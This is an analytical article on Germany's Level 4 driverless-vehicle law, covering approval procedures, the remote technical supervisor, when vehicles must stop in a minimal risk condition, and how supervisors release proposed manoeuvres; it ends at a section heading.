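# Germany's Level 4 driving law and remote technical supervision

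## What the law permits and why it keeps a person outside the vehicle

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act (*Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren*) is a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act (StVG). It allows motor vehicles to drive themselves on public roads, with no driver, in areas that an authority has approved. The vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop, and a qualified person outside it must be available to help.

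A small driverless shuttle bus is carrying passengers between a medical centre and a nursing home when it finds its lane blocked by a stationary van on a two-lane street with a solid centre line. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go round. The shuttle stops, because crossing the line would break the traffic rules, and sends a control room a proposed manoeuvre and data on the scene. The technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) there checks the data and approves the manoeuvre, but the shuttle does the steering. The scene is invented, but the shuttle, the care-home run, the control room and the blocked lane are all examples from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill with its explanatory memorandum.

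### Level 3, Level 4 and the operating area

Germany already allowed some automated cars before 2021, but they still needed a driver. Those cars are Level 3 and the shuttle is Level 4 on the usual scale, which comes from the standards body SAE International. The scale runs from 0, where a human does everything, to 5, where the system can drive in any conditions a competent human could manage. The level depends on how much of the driving task the system takes over. That task includes steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and reacting to traffic.

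At Level 3 the system drives in certain situations and the driver may look away. When the system reaches a limit, it prompts the driver to take over, usually with a few seconds' notice, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the system detects all its limits and can always put the vehicle into a safe state, for instance by stopping at the roadside. The driver's seat can therefore be empty or missing.

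The same paper gives the robotaxi as its example of Level 5, then counts the robotaxis that manufacturers plan for Germany as Level 4. Only the second usage fits the German rules. A taxi that can drive itself only within an approved part of one city is Level 4, even with nobody in the front seats. The government stated in its memorandum that the Act does not deal with Level 5.

A Level 4 vehicle may drive itself only within its defined operating area, which section 1d of the StVG defines as public road space fixed by place and extent. This definition does not mention weather. *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* (Kleemann and Arzt, 2021), an article in the law journal RAW, asked whether it covers only geography or also fog and snow. SAE's own concept, the operational design domain, includes environmental conditions. The government evidently meant to include them too, since it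 wrote in the memorandum that the vehicle must cope with the weather and operating hours of its area. The implementing ordinance of 2022 settles most of the doubt by requiring manufacturers to prove that the vehicle copes safely even with environmental conditions that can occur in the area but that no test can reproduce.

Three parties are responsible for such a vehicle. The manufacturer builds it, declares that it meets the legal requirements and offers training to the people who will run it. The keeper (*Halter*) is the person or company that operates and maintains it and must provide its supervision. The technical supervisor is the natural person who can deactivate the driving function and approve manoeuvres. The government ruled out giving this role to an institution because it feared that an institution's internal organisation would interfere with the supervisor's duties.

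In practice the keeper will be a business or a public body. The German federal government estimated the cost of compliance for private citizens at zero because it assumed that none of them would be keepers in the foreseeable future. Kleemann and Arzt similarly concluded from the text of the Act that someone who wants a car only for personal use could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties.

### From the 2017 rules to the 2026 amendment

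Germany's first rules on automated driving, sections 1a and 1b of the StVG, came into force on 21 June 2017 and cover Level 3. A driver may turn away from the traffic but, according to a Bundestag paper on those rules, must stay alert enough to take back control without delay when the system prompts them or obvious circumstances require it. Driverless technology was still limited to trials, for which an operator needed a companion on board who was ready to intervene at any moment, and often one or more exemptions from the federal states concerned.

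The 2021 Act was meant to move such vehicles from trials into regular service. The government sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 12 February 2021, marked as especially urgent. It argued that waiting for international rules would endanger Germany's leading position. The Bundestag passed the bill on 20 May, the Bundesrat consented on 28 May, and the Act took effect on 28 July 2021. Kleemann and Arzt call the parliamentary procedure hasty.

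The ministry's first draft did not define the minimal risk condition, the safe standstill in which a stopped vehicle waits, because its drafters thought the term was self-explanatory. The government's bill defined it only in terms of the safety of "other road users and third parties", which left out the passengers. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) replaced that definition with one that names the occupants first.

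Most of the practical detail followed in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV, an ordinance dated 24 June 2022 that took effect a week later. It sets the approval procedures, the technical requirements and the requirements for the keeper and supervisor. On 16 July 2025 the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Verkehr) added a separate ordinance for remotely steered vehicles, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025).

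The latest step began with the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a bill of 7 January 2026. It deals mainly with digital driving licences and vehicle papers, digital parking enforcement and data exchange between authorities. On automated driving, it mainly clarifies inconsistent terms. The 2017 rules use "highly or fully automated" driving, and both terms amount to Level 3. EU law uses "fully automated" for Level 4. The 2021 Act calls Level 4 "autonomous", a word that SAE avoids even for Level 5. Kleemann and Arzt had suggested removing "fully automated" from the Level 3 rules and using it for Level 4. The government made a simpler change, merging the two Level 3 terms into "automated" and keeping "autonomous" for Level 4.

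That bill is now law. The transport committee reported on it on 25 March in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026), and the Bundestag adopted it the next day as the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). Parliament amended the bill but did not change the new vocabulary. The Bundesrat (2026) consented on 8 May.

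The Fifth Act is also the law of 12 May 2026 that changed the AFGBV. The ordinance's official consolidated text lists Article 8 of a law of that date as its most recent amendment, and Article 8 of the Fifth Act amends the AFGBV. It changes only section 16, on trial permits, and leaves the rules for regular service and supervision as they were. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste paper, completed on 28 May 2026, still treats the amendment as a bill. Another provision of the Act has given authorities six months instead of three to pursue a traffic offence since 1 July 2026 (Pappelbaum, 2026, *Neue Verjährungsfrist für Bußgeldbescheide ab 1. Juli 2026*).

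### Three permissions

Before the shuttle can carry anyone in regular service, it needs an operating permit, an approval for the area and an ordinary registration. Section 1e of the StVG also sets conditions for the vehicle's technical equipment, which the authority checks when it decides on the operating permit.

The manufacturer applies for the operating permit at the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority. The application must include a declaration that the vehicle meets the functional requirements and will continue to meet them as its components age and wear. It also includes the operating manual, a functional description, a safety concept, an IT security concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. The KBA examines these documents and involves the Federal Office for Information Security in reviewing the IT part. The manufacturer must also supply a vehicle free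 of charge so that the KBA can check whether it has the documented IT security measures.

The AFGBV requires the vehicle to avoid collisions by detecting other road users, bystanders, animals and objects, predicting how they will move, and choosing a suitable braking or evasive manoeuvre. Its predictions must use a maximum deceleration of ten metres per second squared for moving vehicles, roughly that of an emergency stop on a dry road.

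After granting a permit, the KBA must approve any change to the vehicle before the changed vehicle is used. During market surveillance it can demand access to software and algorithms, and it must revoke the permit if, for example, it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb. Under the government's bill, a legal challenge does not suspend the revocation.

For the second permission, the keeper defines the operating area and asks the authority responsible under state law to approve it. On federally administered trunk roads, the federal government's infrastructure company decides instead. The keeper submits a digital map of the route network, describes the purpose and conditions of the service, and proves that deactivation and release will be possible throughout the area at all times. The application includes a certificate of good conduct and an extract from the driving licence register, and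 the supervisor must also provide an extract from the register of driver fitness.

The authority must then establish that this vehicle, with the abilities stated in its operating permit, can manage the driving task on these roads by itself, and that the road infrastructure suits it. It also checks that the service would not endanger people considerably more than local traffic already does. The assessment excludes unforeseeable events such as force majeure. The transport ministry published a guide for assessors in 2024 to keep the states' decisions consistent, but it is only a recommendation.

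Splitting the approval in this way allows a vehicle with limited abilities to enter service. The Bundesregierung explained that if the vehicle cannot follow the traffic rules at some location, that location is excluded from the operating area and the rest can remain. Its examples were level crossings without barriers and roads with adjoining farm and forest tracks. Several identical vehicles can share one approval, and a vehicle can have more than one operating area. However, the keeper has no guarantee that the roads will stay open or unchanged.

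Registration, the third permission, is the one that every car needs.

A KBA operating permit under these rules is valid only in Germany because of how the government dealt with EU law in 2021. The EU's regulation on vehicle approval, (EU) 2018/858, assumes a driver throughout, with requirements for the driver's seat, the steering and the field of vision. The government concluded that a vehicle with no place for a driver might legally be a robot, and that Germany was therefore free to make its own rules for it. Kleemann and Arzt were unconvinced, since the Act itself calls it a motor vehicle. They thought the government could have considered the EU's exemption for new technologies, but admitted that the European Commission might have refused it or taken a long time over each case. They accepted a purely national permit as a defensible stopgap.

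The draft of the AFGBV sent to the Bundesrat in 2022 still stated that Europe had no sufficient framework. In August of that year the Commission supplied a partial one with Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which opened EU type approval to Level 4 driving systems for transport within a defined area, transport on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. The approval is valid across the Union, but only for small series of at most 1,500 vehicles a year. In July 2022 the Commission had justified this limit on the grounds that the technical challenges remained high and the industry itself expected low volumes for two or three years. It planned to develop rules for larger series by July 2024. In May 2026 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste still described the small series as the only route to EU approval, and reported that studies and companies identify the lack of internationally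 harmonised rules as the biggest obstacle to a broad market launch. German cities nevertheless host many Level 4 public transport trials.

### The Vienna Convention and the supervisor

A vehicle that can do the whole driving task and stop itself safely does not obviously need a supervisor. The idea of requiring one was also somewhat surprising because, as Kleemann and Arzt observe, legal debate in Germany had concentrated on levels of automation, liability and moral dilemmas, and had treated control from outside the vehicle as a marginal topic or a transitional technology.

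German law requires a person outside the vehicle mostly because of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds Germany. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Articles 8 and 13 require that driver to keep the vehicle under control. Article 8(5bis), added later, relaxed the duty of control but kept the requirement of a driver. Under this provision, a system is compatible with the duty of control if the driver can override it or switch it off, or if it conforms to UN vehicle regulations. This helped with automatic emergency braking, for example.

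The German government wrote that, to make the Act compatible with international rules, it had to introduce a responsible person who could deactivate the vehicle or approve manoeuvres from outside. It argued that the driver of an ordinary vehicle ensures that it stops when necessary, and that this purpose is still served if another person can stop it. To support the claim that this person can be elsewhere, the government relied on a September 2018 resolution by the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety (WP.1), the UN working party responsible for the convention. It read the resolution as permitting driverless vehicles if a person can deactivate them from inside or solely from outside, at any distance. Section 1e of the StVG therefore requires that the supervisor be able to deactivate the driving function at all times.

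Kleemann and Arzt checked the resolution and did not find this in it. The nearest passage recommends that automated driving systems should "enable their deactivation in a safe manner", but does not specify who should deactivate them or from where. The recommendations on human conduct that follow address the "users" of such systems, who should understand whether and when they need to take dynamic control to complete a journey. This seems to describe people in the vehicle much more than staff in a control room. Kleemann and Arzt conclude that the government may have gone beyond the resolution, and that the 2018 text still requires somebody on board.

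They have the better case on the wording. The missing phrase about distance could well come from a German explanation of how the resolution applies in domestic law, which the government's own memorandum cites together with the resolution. But the quoted passages do not establish that somebody must sit in the vehicle, because they do not deal with an empty vehicle. A resolution of this kind can also only recommend, so it could support a generous reading of the treaty but could not change the requirement of a driver.

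The enacted text reduces the problem slightly by letting passengers, as well as the supervisor, deactivate the driving function. In an empty shuttle, only the supervisor can do this, and Kleemann and Arzt could not tell from the memorandum whether the government meant to permit empty runs.

WP.1 had already agreed to add a new Article 34bis to the convention, which would provide a firmer basis than the 2018 resolution. Under the article, the requirement of a driver counts as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical and operational requirements. Neither the Act nor the draft AFGBV referred to the article, and the government relied on the resolution instead.

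Article 34bis makes the dispute much less important, because it returns the question to national law. German law still requires a supervisor, so a vehicle without one would fail the national requirements and therefore the condition in Article 34bis. But that requirement is now Germany's own choice. If parliament decided to exempt a certain class of vehicle, the old argument about a driver would no longer prevent it.

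Apart from the treaties, there is a practical reason to keep the supervisor. The government expected that the technology would at first be unable to resolve some situations that human drivers settle by being considerate and bending the rules slightly. Its example is the van on the street with the solid line, where a vehicle that obeys every rule to the letter needs somebody who can let it past. Kleemann and Arzt thought the supervisor might be an interim solution, obsolete once states agreed on international rules, or a model for other countries. They considered the second outcome quite possible because many hurdles remained in infrastructure, connectivity and the technology itself.

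### More than yes or no, less than driving

The supervisor approves or rejects manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. Where the vehicle cannot manage a situation, section 1e(3) of the government's bill also has the supervisor specify an alternative manoeuvre. The Bundesregierung wrote in the memorandum that this should be possible as far as the technology allows. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself, but must first check the instruction. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse and go into the minimal risk condition. The supervisor can also switch off the driving function at any time, must assess the vehicle's status signals, and must contact the passengers once the vehicle has stopped itself.

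The technical supervisor does not steer the vehicle, which always executes the supervisor's instructions itself. Kleemann and Arzt leave open which of two SAE terms applies to this role. A "remote fallback-ready user" takes over the entire control of a Level 3 vehicle from a distance, in real time, when the system issues a request. In "remote assistance", a person outside the vehicle provides information or permission while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Only remote assistance matches the German supervisor's role. A company that wants a person to steer remotely has to rely on the ordinance of 2025.

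The supervisor's role is also limited. The German federal government expected the vehicle to need the supervisor's help mostly when it is standing safely and cannot determine whether a manoeuvre is allowed. If a problem arises while the vehicle is moving and leaves a second or less to react, the vehicle has to handle it alone, in every driving situation that can occur in its operating area.

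## When the vehicle must stop on its own

A Level 4 vehicle that can no longer continue safely or lawfully must bring itself to a standstill, even if no one in the control room has noticed the problem. The StVG calls this standstill the minimal risk condition (*risikominimaler Zustand*). Section 1d(4) defines it, and section 1e(2) lists the events that require the vehicle to enter it.

### The definition

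Under section 1d(4), the vehicle stops at the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights, either by itself or when the technical supervisor tells it to. This is meant to give the occupants, other road users and third parties the greatest possible safety, with appropriate regard to the traffic.

The criminal law scholar Eric Hilgendorf had criticised the government's definition for leaving out the occupants and objected to the word "risk-minimal". The Bundestag later added the occupants, and Kleemann and Arzt consider that the final wording at least partly met both objections. It is not clear whether Hilgendorf prompted the change. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the transport committee's report on the bill, explains the change in one sentence as making the definition more concrete and mentions no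 critic.

The committee also extended the vehicle's duties. In the Bundesregierung's bill, the requirements to turn on the hazard lights and stop in a safe place appeared only in section 1e(2) no. 7, which deals with system limits, faults and the edge of the operating area. The bill did not explicitly impose them on a vehicle that stopped because it had lost its radio link. The committee moved both requirements into the definition, so they now apply to every stop. The Bundestag adopted this wording the next day.

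Hilgendorf's objection to the word "minimal" is still partly valid. The risk is minimal only relative to the vehicle's other options at that moment, so it may still be high. A vehicle that breaks down in the middle lane of a motorway and cannot move satisfies the definition if it has turned on its hazard lights.

### What triggers a stop

The shuttle behind the parked van is an example of the first trigger. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter the minimal risk condition by itself. The shuttle therefore has to recognise that its lane is blocked, the centre line is solid and there is no lawful way round. The release procedure then begins.

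Kleemann and Arzt doubted that this was realistic. Every obstacle behind a solid line would lead to a stop, a proposal, a human decision and then a further check by the vehicle. The AFGBV is based on the assumption that a vehicle will need the supervisor only in exceptional situations, but delivery vans block lanes every day in most cities. A shuttle that has stopped behind a bus letting passengers off has no reason to put its hazard lights on, but neither the Act nor the ordinance specifies when such ordinary waiting becomes a minimal risk condition.

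A system limit is a situation that the vehicle's equipment was not built to handle, such as fog too dense for its sensors. The vehicle must recognise when it has reached a limit and stop. Under the AFGBV, if weather or road conditions weaken the sensors, the equipment must compensate for the added risk, and the vehicle must adapt its path and speed, stopping if necessary. In thickening fog, the shuttle should therefore slow down first and stop only when no speed is safe. Recognising a limit is the difficult part, because data from a partly blinded sensor does not necessarily show what is missing.

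The vehicle must also stop at the edge of its operating area, even if the road continues and nothing is wrong. A person can then take over and drive it manually. The vehicle must prompt that person with increasing intensity, for example with progressively louder tones, and add a warning if standing there would obstruct traffic. This trigger is the easiest to plan for because the boundary is known in advance. A keeper can end routes at a depot or lay-by, though an unexpected diversion could still bring a vehicle to the boundary at a bad place to stop.

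Another trigger is an unsafe instruction, which the vehicle must refuse. For example, the supervisor might tell the shuttle to pass the van because the camera picture does not show a cyclist coming up beside it. Under the AFGBV, the vehicle must refuse even unsafe manoeuvres that it proposed, which makes sense because the scene may have changed while the supervisor was deciding. The vehicle will usually be stationary already, so refusing means staying where it is.

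The supervisor or a passenger can also stop the vehicle by deactivating the driving function. The Bundestag's transport committee described the passengers' version as an emergency off switch that makes the vehicle put itself into the minimal risk condition. "Deactivation" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because part of the driving function must keep working at least until the vehicle has found a suitable place and stopped there. If a passenger presses the button on a level crossing, for example, the shuttle should not stop on the rails. The committee took up the idea from discussions with consumer representatives and justified it by the passengers' subjective feeling of safety, without claiming that the switch would prevent accidents.

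The two remaining triggers, a technical fault and a lost or compromised radio link, have more detailed rules.

### Faults, walking pace and approval tests

The AFGBV requires the vehicle to monitor constantly whether all the equipment it needs for driving is working. If a fault affects equipment the vehicle needs to take part in traffic safely, it must go into the minimal risk condition. A vehicle without conventional controls must also record technical data for this monitoring and report the fault to the supervisor without delay. In a vehicle with conventional controls, it must be impossible to reactivate the autonomous function while the fault lasts. The equipment may compensate for ordinary wear, so the vehicle can continue its journey as long as it still meets the functional requirements.

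After a defect, the vehicle must use a separate emergency driving function (*Notfahrfunktion*) to reach its stopping place. In this mode, it may drive only at walking pace and with its hazard lights on. The walking-pace limit does not apply for as long as the vehicle needs to brake from its normal driving speed.

This rule lets a damaged shuttle creep out of a junction instead of blocking it, covering 20 metres in 12 seconds at 6 km/h. It is less convincing on longer or faster roads. A vehicle 500 metres from the end of a tunnel would need five minutes to get out, with traffic coming up behind it. A lorry on a motorway might steer onto the hard shoulder while it is still braking, but without one it could have to crawl a long way. The ordinance does not distinguish here between minor and serious defects.

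The walking-pace rule applies only to defects. A vehicle without defects that has to stop because of a network failure may continue at an ordinary speed to a suitable stopping place.

The manufacturer has to show that all this works before the KBA grants the operating permit. The AFGBV says that every relevant requirement, and every dangerous scenario identified in the manufacturer's safety concept, must be tested at least in simulation. The dangerous scenarios must be tested with at least three different sets of parameters. Tests in real traffic are also compulsory. Testers may deliberately cause faults, for example by disconnecting a sensor on a real vehicle, or take the vehicle into surroundings for which it was not intended, but the rules do not require these tests.

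The manufacturer must validate its simulation tools against a representative selection of real tests, and the simulated and real results must not differ significantly. The technical service, an inspection body that can carry out checks for the KBA, may require more real tests if it considers them necessary.

Choosing which faults to test is harder. The KBA selects its scenarios from a catalogue that the manufacturer has written, so the tests may omit a failure that the manufacturer never thought of. To limit this risk, the AFGBV requires a systematic hazard analysis, which must include the situations hardest for the equipment to handle, and empirical evidence that the tests cover enough. The tests must also be suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people. The technical annex sets no maximum failure rate for the stop itself, but refers to industry standards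 such as ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles.

### When the radio link drops

Section 1e(2) no. 10 requires the vehicle to have sufficiently stable radio links, in particular to the supervisor, and to protect them against unauthorised intervention. If the link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to it, the vehicle must put itself into the minimal risk condition.

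Losing the link to the supervisor is a strange reason for a Level 4 vehicle to stop, because its sensors, brakes and software still work and it can handle the road as well as before. The rule makes more sense in light of the government's argument about the Vienna Convention, which depends on a person being able to deactivate the vehicle at all times. Without the link, nobody outside can do that, so the vehicle does what deactivation would have made it do. Stopping also makes practical sense, since the supervisor could not release a manoeuvre or talk to the passengers.

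As a side effect, anybody who can jam the link can stop the vehicle. The AFGBV requires encrypted connections based on open, established standards, which makes it difficult to send false commands, but encryption does not prevent jamming. During the committee's deliberations, the party Die Linke complained that the bill did not account for the dangers of cyberattacks, which experts had raised at the public hearing. The ordinance later added most of the requirements of UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. These reduce the danger of a takeover, but jamming can still stop the vehicle because the Act is designed to make it stop when the link fails.

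Kleemann and Arzt asked whether the vehicle must stop immediately when the connection drops, or within a time limit that the AFGBV would set. The final AFGBV sets no time limit. Its technical annex also does not define how long an interruption must last to count as a broken link, although mobile connections often drop briefly and recover.

A vehicle that braked sharply in its lane at every short interruption would hardly meet the definition of the minimal risk condition, which requires appropriate regard to the traffic and the safest possible place to stop. But a vehicle that carried on with a half-hour trip would violate no. 10. The best reading is that the vehicle must begin to end its journey once the link is really lost, but may take the time it needs to reach a suitable place. The manufacturer defines how many seconds without a connection count as a loss in its safety concept, which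 the KBA examines, so two manufacturers could choose quite different values and both receive a permit.

Kleemann and Arzt also asked whether the vehicle should use wireless LAN, mobile communications or both, and whether either would be available in sufficient quality. The AFGBV mentions a wide-area network connection only as an example and sets no minimum bandwidth or maximum delay.

Kleemann and Arzt also considered an objection from the VDA, the car industry's association, that the Act tied a vehicle's approval to the performance of a third party, the network operator. They accepted that this was partly true, but replied that manufacturers also depend on third parties for other parts and could invest in the network if necessary. The comparison with parts is not entirely fair, because a manufacturer can test a supplier's brake before installing it and reject a bad one, but cannot test how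 a mobile network will perform on a particular street next winter.

The AFGBV largely solves this by dividing the burden between manufacturer and keeper. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle's own equipment is secure and reacts correctly when the link fails. The keeper must prove that deactivation and release are possible at all times in the particular operating area. The keeper may therefore lose a route because of a dead spot without the manufacturer losing the operating permit. This division seems sensible because the keeper can choose the roads and sign contracts with more than one network operator.

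Nobody can guarantee a radio connection at all times, and the Act allows for occasional failures. The keeper's proof can sensibly mean only that coverage is good along the whole route and that the vehicle stops automatically when the connection fails. If the authority learns that deactivation or release is no longer assured, it must revoke the approval of the area. That is a drastic response to a network problem that may last only a few weeks. The AFGBV provides for suspension instead when road infrastructure is temporarily unsuitable, but it does not expressly extend this to the mobile network.

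A regional outage would also affect every vehicle on the same network at once. They would be following the rules by stopping, but together they could block many streets.

### Whether a stopped vehicle is safe

All these rules are based on the assumption that a vehicle in difficulty is safer stopped than moving, but a stopped vehicle can also be dangerous. Under the AFGBV, if a vehicle in the minimal risk condition endangers traffic, someone must remove it from the road without delay. The digital industry association Bitkom asks for a more workable interpretation of this duty in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026).

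The most detailed German work on where to stop predates the legal definition. In *Risikobewertung unterschiedlicher Umsetzungsszenarien des Überführens eines automatisch gesteuerten Fahrzeugs*, Meyna, Heinrich and colleagues studied stops on motorways for the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). They defined the minimal risk condition as a standstill at a safe place and sorted faults into four classes by how much they limit the vehicle. If the limitation is low or moderate, the vehicle should move right one lane at a time to the hard shoulder. If it is great or very great, the vehicle must stop in its own lane.

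For each lane change, the vehicle has to assess the traffic flow, check whether the manoeuvre is feasible, allow for unexpected events and then decide. Meyna and colleagues expressed these steps in Boolean logic, in which each condition is either true or false, and showed by example how to assign them probabilities. They did not measure how often real vehicles succeed. They also point out that the vehicle may have to repeat the feasibility check several times while it waits for a gap, and that this delay is a problem for a vehicle that is losing its ability to drive.

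This suggests that finding "the safest possible place" takes more than a map of lay-bys and hard shoulders. The vehicle has to assess how badly it is damaged, estimate whether it can still reach each place, and compare the danger of getting there with the danger of stopping where it is. Stopping in a live lane may be justified if the steering is failing, but not if the vehicle has only lost its radio link.

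Lawyers who worked on the same project concluded that stopping in a lane normally creates a higher operational risk than stopping on the hard shoulder. In both cases, the risk usually lasts until somebody has properly secured the scene. German traffic rules require a warning triangle behind a broken-down vehicle, but Kleemann and Arzt point out that the government did not explain who would place one behind an empty vehicle. Hazard lights help, but they are on the vehicle and may be invisible to a driver approaching round a bend.

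Braking itself carries a risk. A vehicle that a person drives remotely may have no automation that can take over, so many concepts make it brake to a standstill as soon as the connection fails. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, by Brettin, Braun and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig, examines what happens to a car following close behind.

The researchers took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of real traffic on a straight urban road, choosing moments when one vehicle was clearly following another. In each scene, they simulated a connection loss that made the front vehicle brake at once, and the driver behind reacted after a delay of up to 2.5 seconds. They modelled that driver in two ways. In the first model, the driver brakes at a constant 3.41 metres per second squared after the delay. In the second, the "intelligent driver model", the driver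 adjusts braking to the distance and speed. The researchers then repeated the simulation with the front vehicle braking half as hard.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s²: constant braking / intelligent driver model | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s²: constant braking / intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8.1% / 8.7% | 1.1% / 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% / 46.7% | 6.2% / 7.2% |
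| 2.0 s | 49.0% / 73.1% | 19.1% / 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% / 86.1% | 37.4% / 82.6% |

The percentages are the share of starting scenes that ended in a rear-end collision. They are not accident rates, because many scenes come from consecutive frames of the same two vehicles and the simulation does not account for how often connections fail or how often another vehicle is following closely. It also leaves out steering and automatic emergency brakes. The longest reaction times come from the literature and are meant to cover nearly all drivers, so a typical driver probably belongs in the upper half of the table. Even there, an immediate stop leads to a collision in a substantial share of scenes.

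The rates do not apply to the German Level 4 vehicle. It can still drive when the link drops, so it can slow down gently, turn into a side street or continue to the next bus stop. It must also monitor the traffic behind it to detect lane changes. Brettin and colleagues restrict their conclusions to remote driving and leave vehicles with their own driving system for later work.

The cause of the simulated collisions still applies to Level 4 vehicles. The driver behind can see a red light or a child in the road and prepare for the car in front to brake, but can't see a lost connection, an internal fault, a system limit or a passenger pressing the emergency switch. When a serious fault forces a Level 4 vehicle to stop hard in its lane, the driver behind is in much the same position as in the simulation.

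In the simpler model, halving the deceleration cut the share of collisions from 27.4% to 6.2% at a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. A gentler stop takes longer and raises the danger of hitting something in front, which the simulation did not cover. A Level 4 vehicle can balance these risks better because it can still detect what is ahead. For vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers, the AFGBV limits acceleration in regular service to 2.4 metres per second squared, which lies between the two simulated values. If the shuttle keeps to this limit when it ends a journey, it protects the people behind it as well as those on board.

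There is less evidence on what happens after the vehicle has stopped. Brettin and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Tandon and colleagues, who analysed reports of incidents in which autonomous vehicles used their fallback behaviour and obstructed traffic. The study supports the view that a badly placed stop can create new dangers, but incident reports cannot show how many stops went well.

Where the vehicle stops matters most in tunnels and at junctions. The definition does not forbid stopping in either, and the AFGBV's technical annex has no special rule for them. A vehicle that can still move should clear the junction or drive out of the tunnel, because almost any place beyond it will be safer. A vehicle that has lost its brakes or steering may be unable to do so.

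Those cases have to be dealt with before the journey. In the safety concept, the manufacturer can restrict the operating area or call for changes to the road or its signs, and the authority that approves the area can attach conditions. A keeper who wants to run a shuttle through a long tunnel without emergency bays should have to show where it will stop if something fails halfway. If the keeper has no good answer, the operating area should exclude the tunnel.

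## How the supervisor decides on a proposed manoeuvre

A shuttle that is working properly and has plenty of room to pass a parked delivery van may still have to stop behind it, because passing would mean crossing a solid line. The technical supervisor can give the shuttle permission to pass, called a release (*Freigabe*), but only under certain conditions.

### From the stop to the release

In one example, a shuttle has stopped with its hazard lights on behind a van that is standing on a two-way street while its driver delivers parcels. Section 1e(2) no. 4 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG) requires the shuttle to propose possible manoeuvres for continuing the journey and to send data that allow the supervisor to decide. The shuttle proposes to pull out, pass the van at 10 km/h and return to its lane after 30 metres, and sends camera pictures and the planned path with the proposal.

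When a request to approve a manoeuvre arrives, the supervisor is probably busy with something else. The Act does not require anyone to watch the shuttle constantly. The German federal government described the role as an *Evidenzkontrolle*, a check that begins only when the equipment shows that action is needed. The request therefore has to be visible, audible or otherwise perceptible in the control room.

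The supervisor first has to establish that the van is parked. If it is the last vehicle in a queue at a traffic light, a shuttle passing it could end up in the oncoming lane with no gap to return to. A person can quickly tell that the van is parked from an open rear door and an empty driver's seat, but these signs may be harder for software to interpret.

The supervisor also has to consider oncoming traffic. The shuttle needs about 11 seconds to cover the 30 metres, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 150 metres in that time. The supervisor would therefore have to see about 180 metres of empty road, and even then a car could turn in from a side street a moment later. So the supervisor can judge whether passing the van is reasonable, but the shuttle has to choose when to do it.

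If the supervisor releases the manoeuvre, the shuttle waits for a gap and drives round the van.

If the supervisor refuses, the shuttle stays where it is. Section 1f prescribes no procedure for this case, but the shuttle can propose another manoeuvre, since no. 4 refers to manoeuvres in the plural. The supervisor can also specify one, if the manufacturer has built the shuttle to accept it. Or the van driver may come back and drive off, so that the shuttle can continue in its own lane. In the meantime, the supervisor has to talk to the passengers and make sure that the stationary shuttle does not endanger traffic.

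### When the supervisor must release

Section 1f(2) no. 1 obliges the supervisor to assess the proposed manoeuvre and to release it as soon as three conditions hold: the vehicle has indicated the manoeuvre perceptibly, its data allow the supervisor to judge the situation, and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic safety. Once these conditions hold, the supervisor may not keep the shuttle stopped merely as a precaution.

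The government's bill contained only the first two conditions. Read literally, it would have obliged a supervisor to release a manoeuvre even if the data clearly showed it was dangerous.

The Bundesrat raised a related problem, recorded in the Bundesregierung's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2021). It pointed out that a "manoeuvre" normally involves movement, so the clause might suggest that the supervisor always had to release some kind of movement. Yet if a vehicle has already stopped in front of an obstacle, leaving it there may be the only way to prevent a collision. The government agreed in its reply, which appears in the same document.

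The Bundestag's transport committee then rewrote the clause, adding the duty to assess the manoeuvre and the condition about traffic safety. The Bundesrat had also argued that leaving a vehicle in place should require a decision and a release, because a stopped vehicle can be a dangerous obstacle. The committee's wording does not require this, so a supervisor who finds the manoeuvre unsafe only has to withhold the release.

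The committee also clarified that the data must enable the supervisor to make the judgement, whereas the bill had not specified who had to be able to judge. If low sun blinds the shuttle's front camera and the supervisor cannot see the oncoming lane, the supervisor has no duty to release the manoeuvre. The clause does not expressly forbid releasing it, but the supervisor cannot know that it is safe, so refusal is the only defensible answer.

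Once all three conditions hold, the supervisor must approve the manoeuvre. Even a supervisor who disapproves of crossing solid lines on principle must let the shuttle pass the van. The Act gives no figure for how quickly the supervisor must do this.

### Manoeuvres that the supervisor specifies

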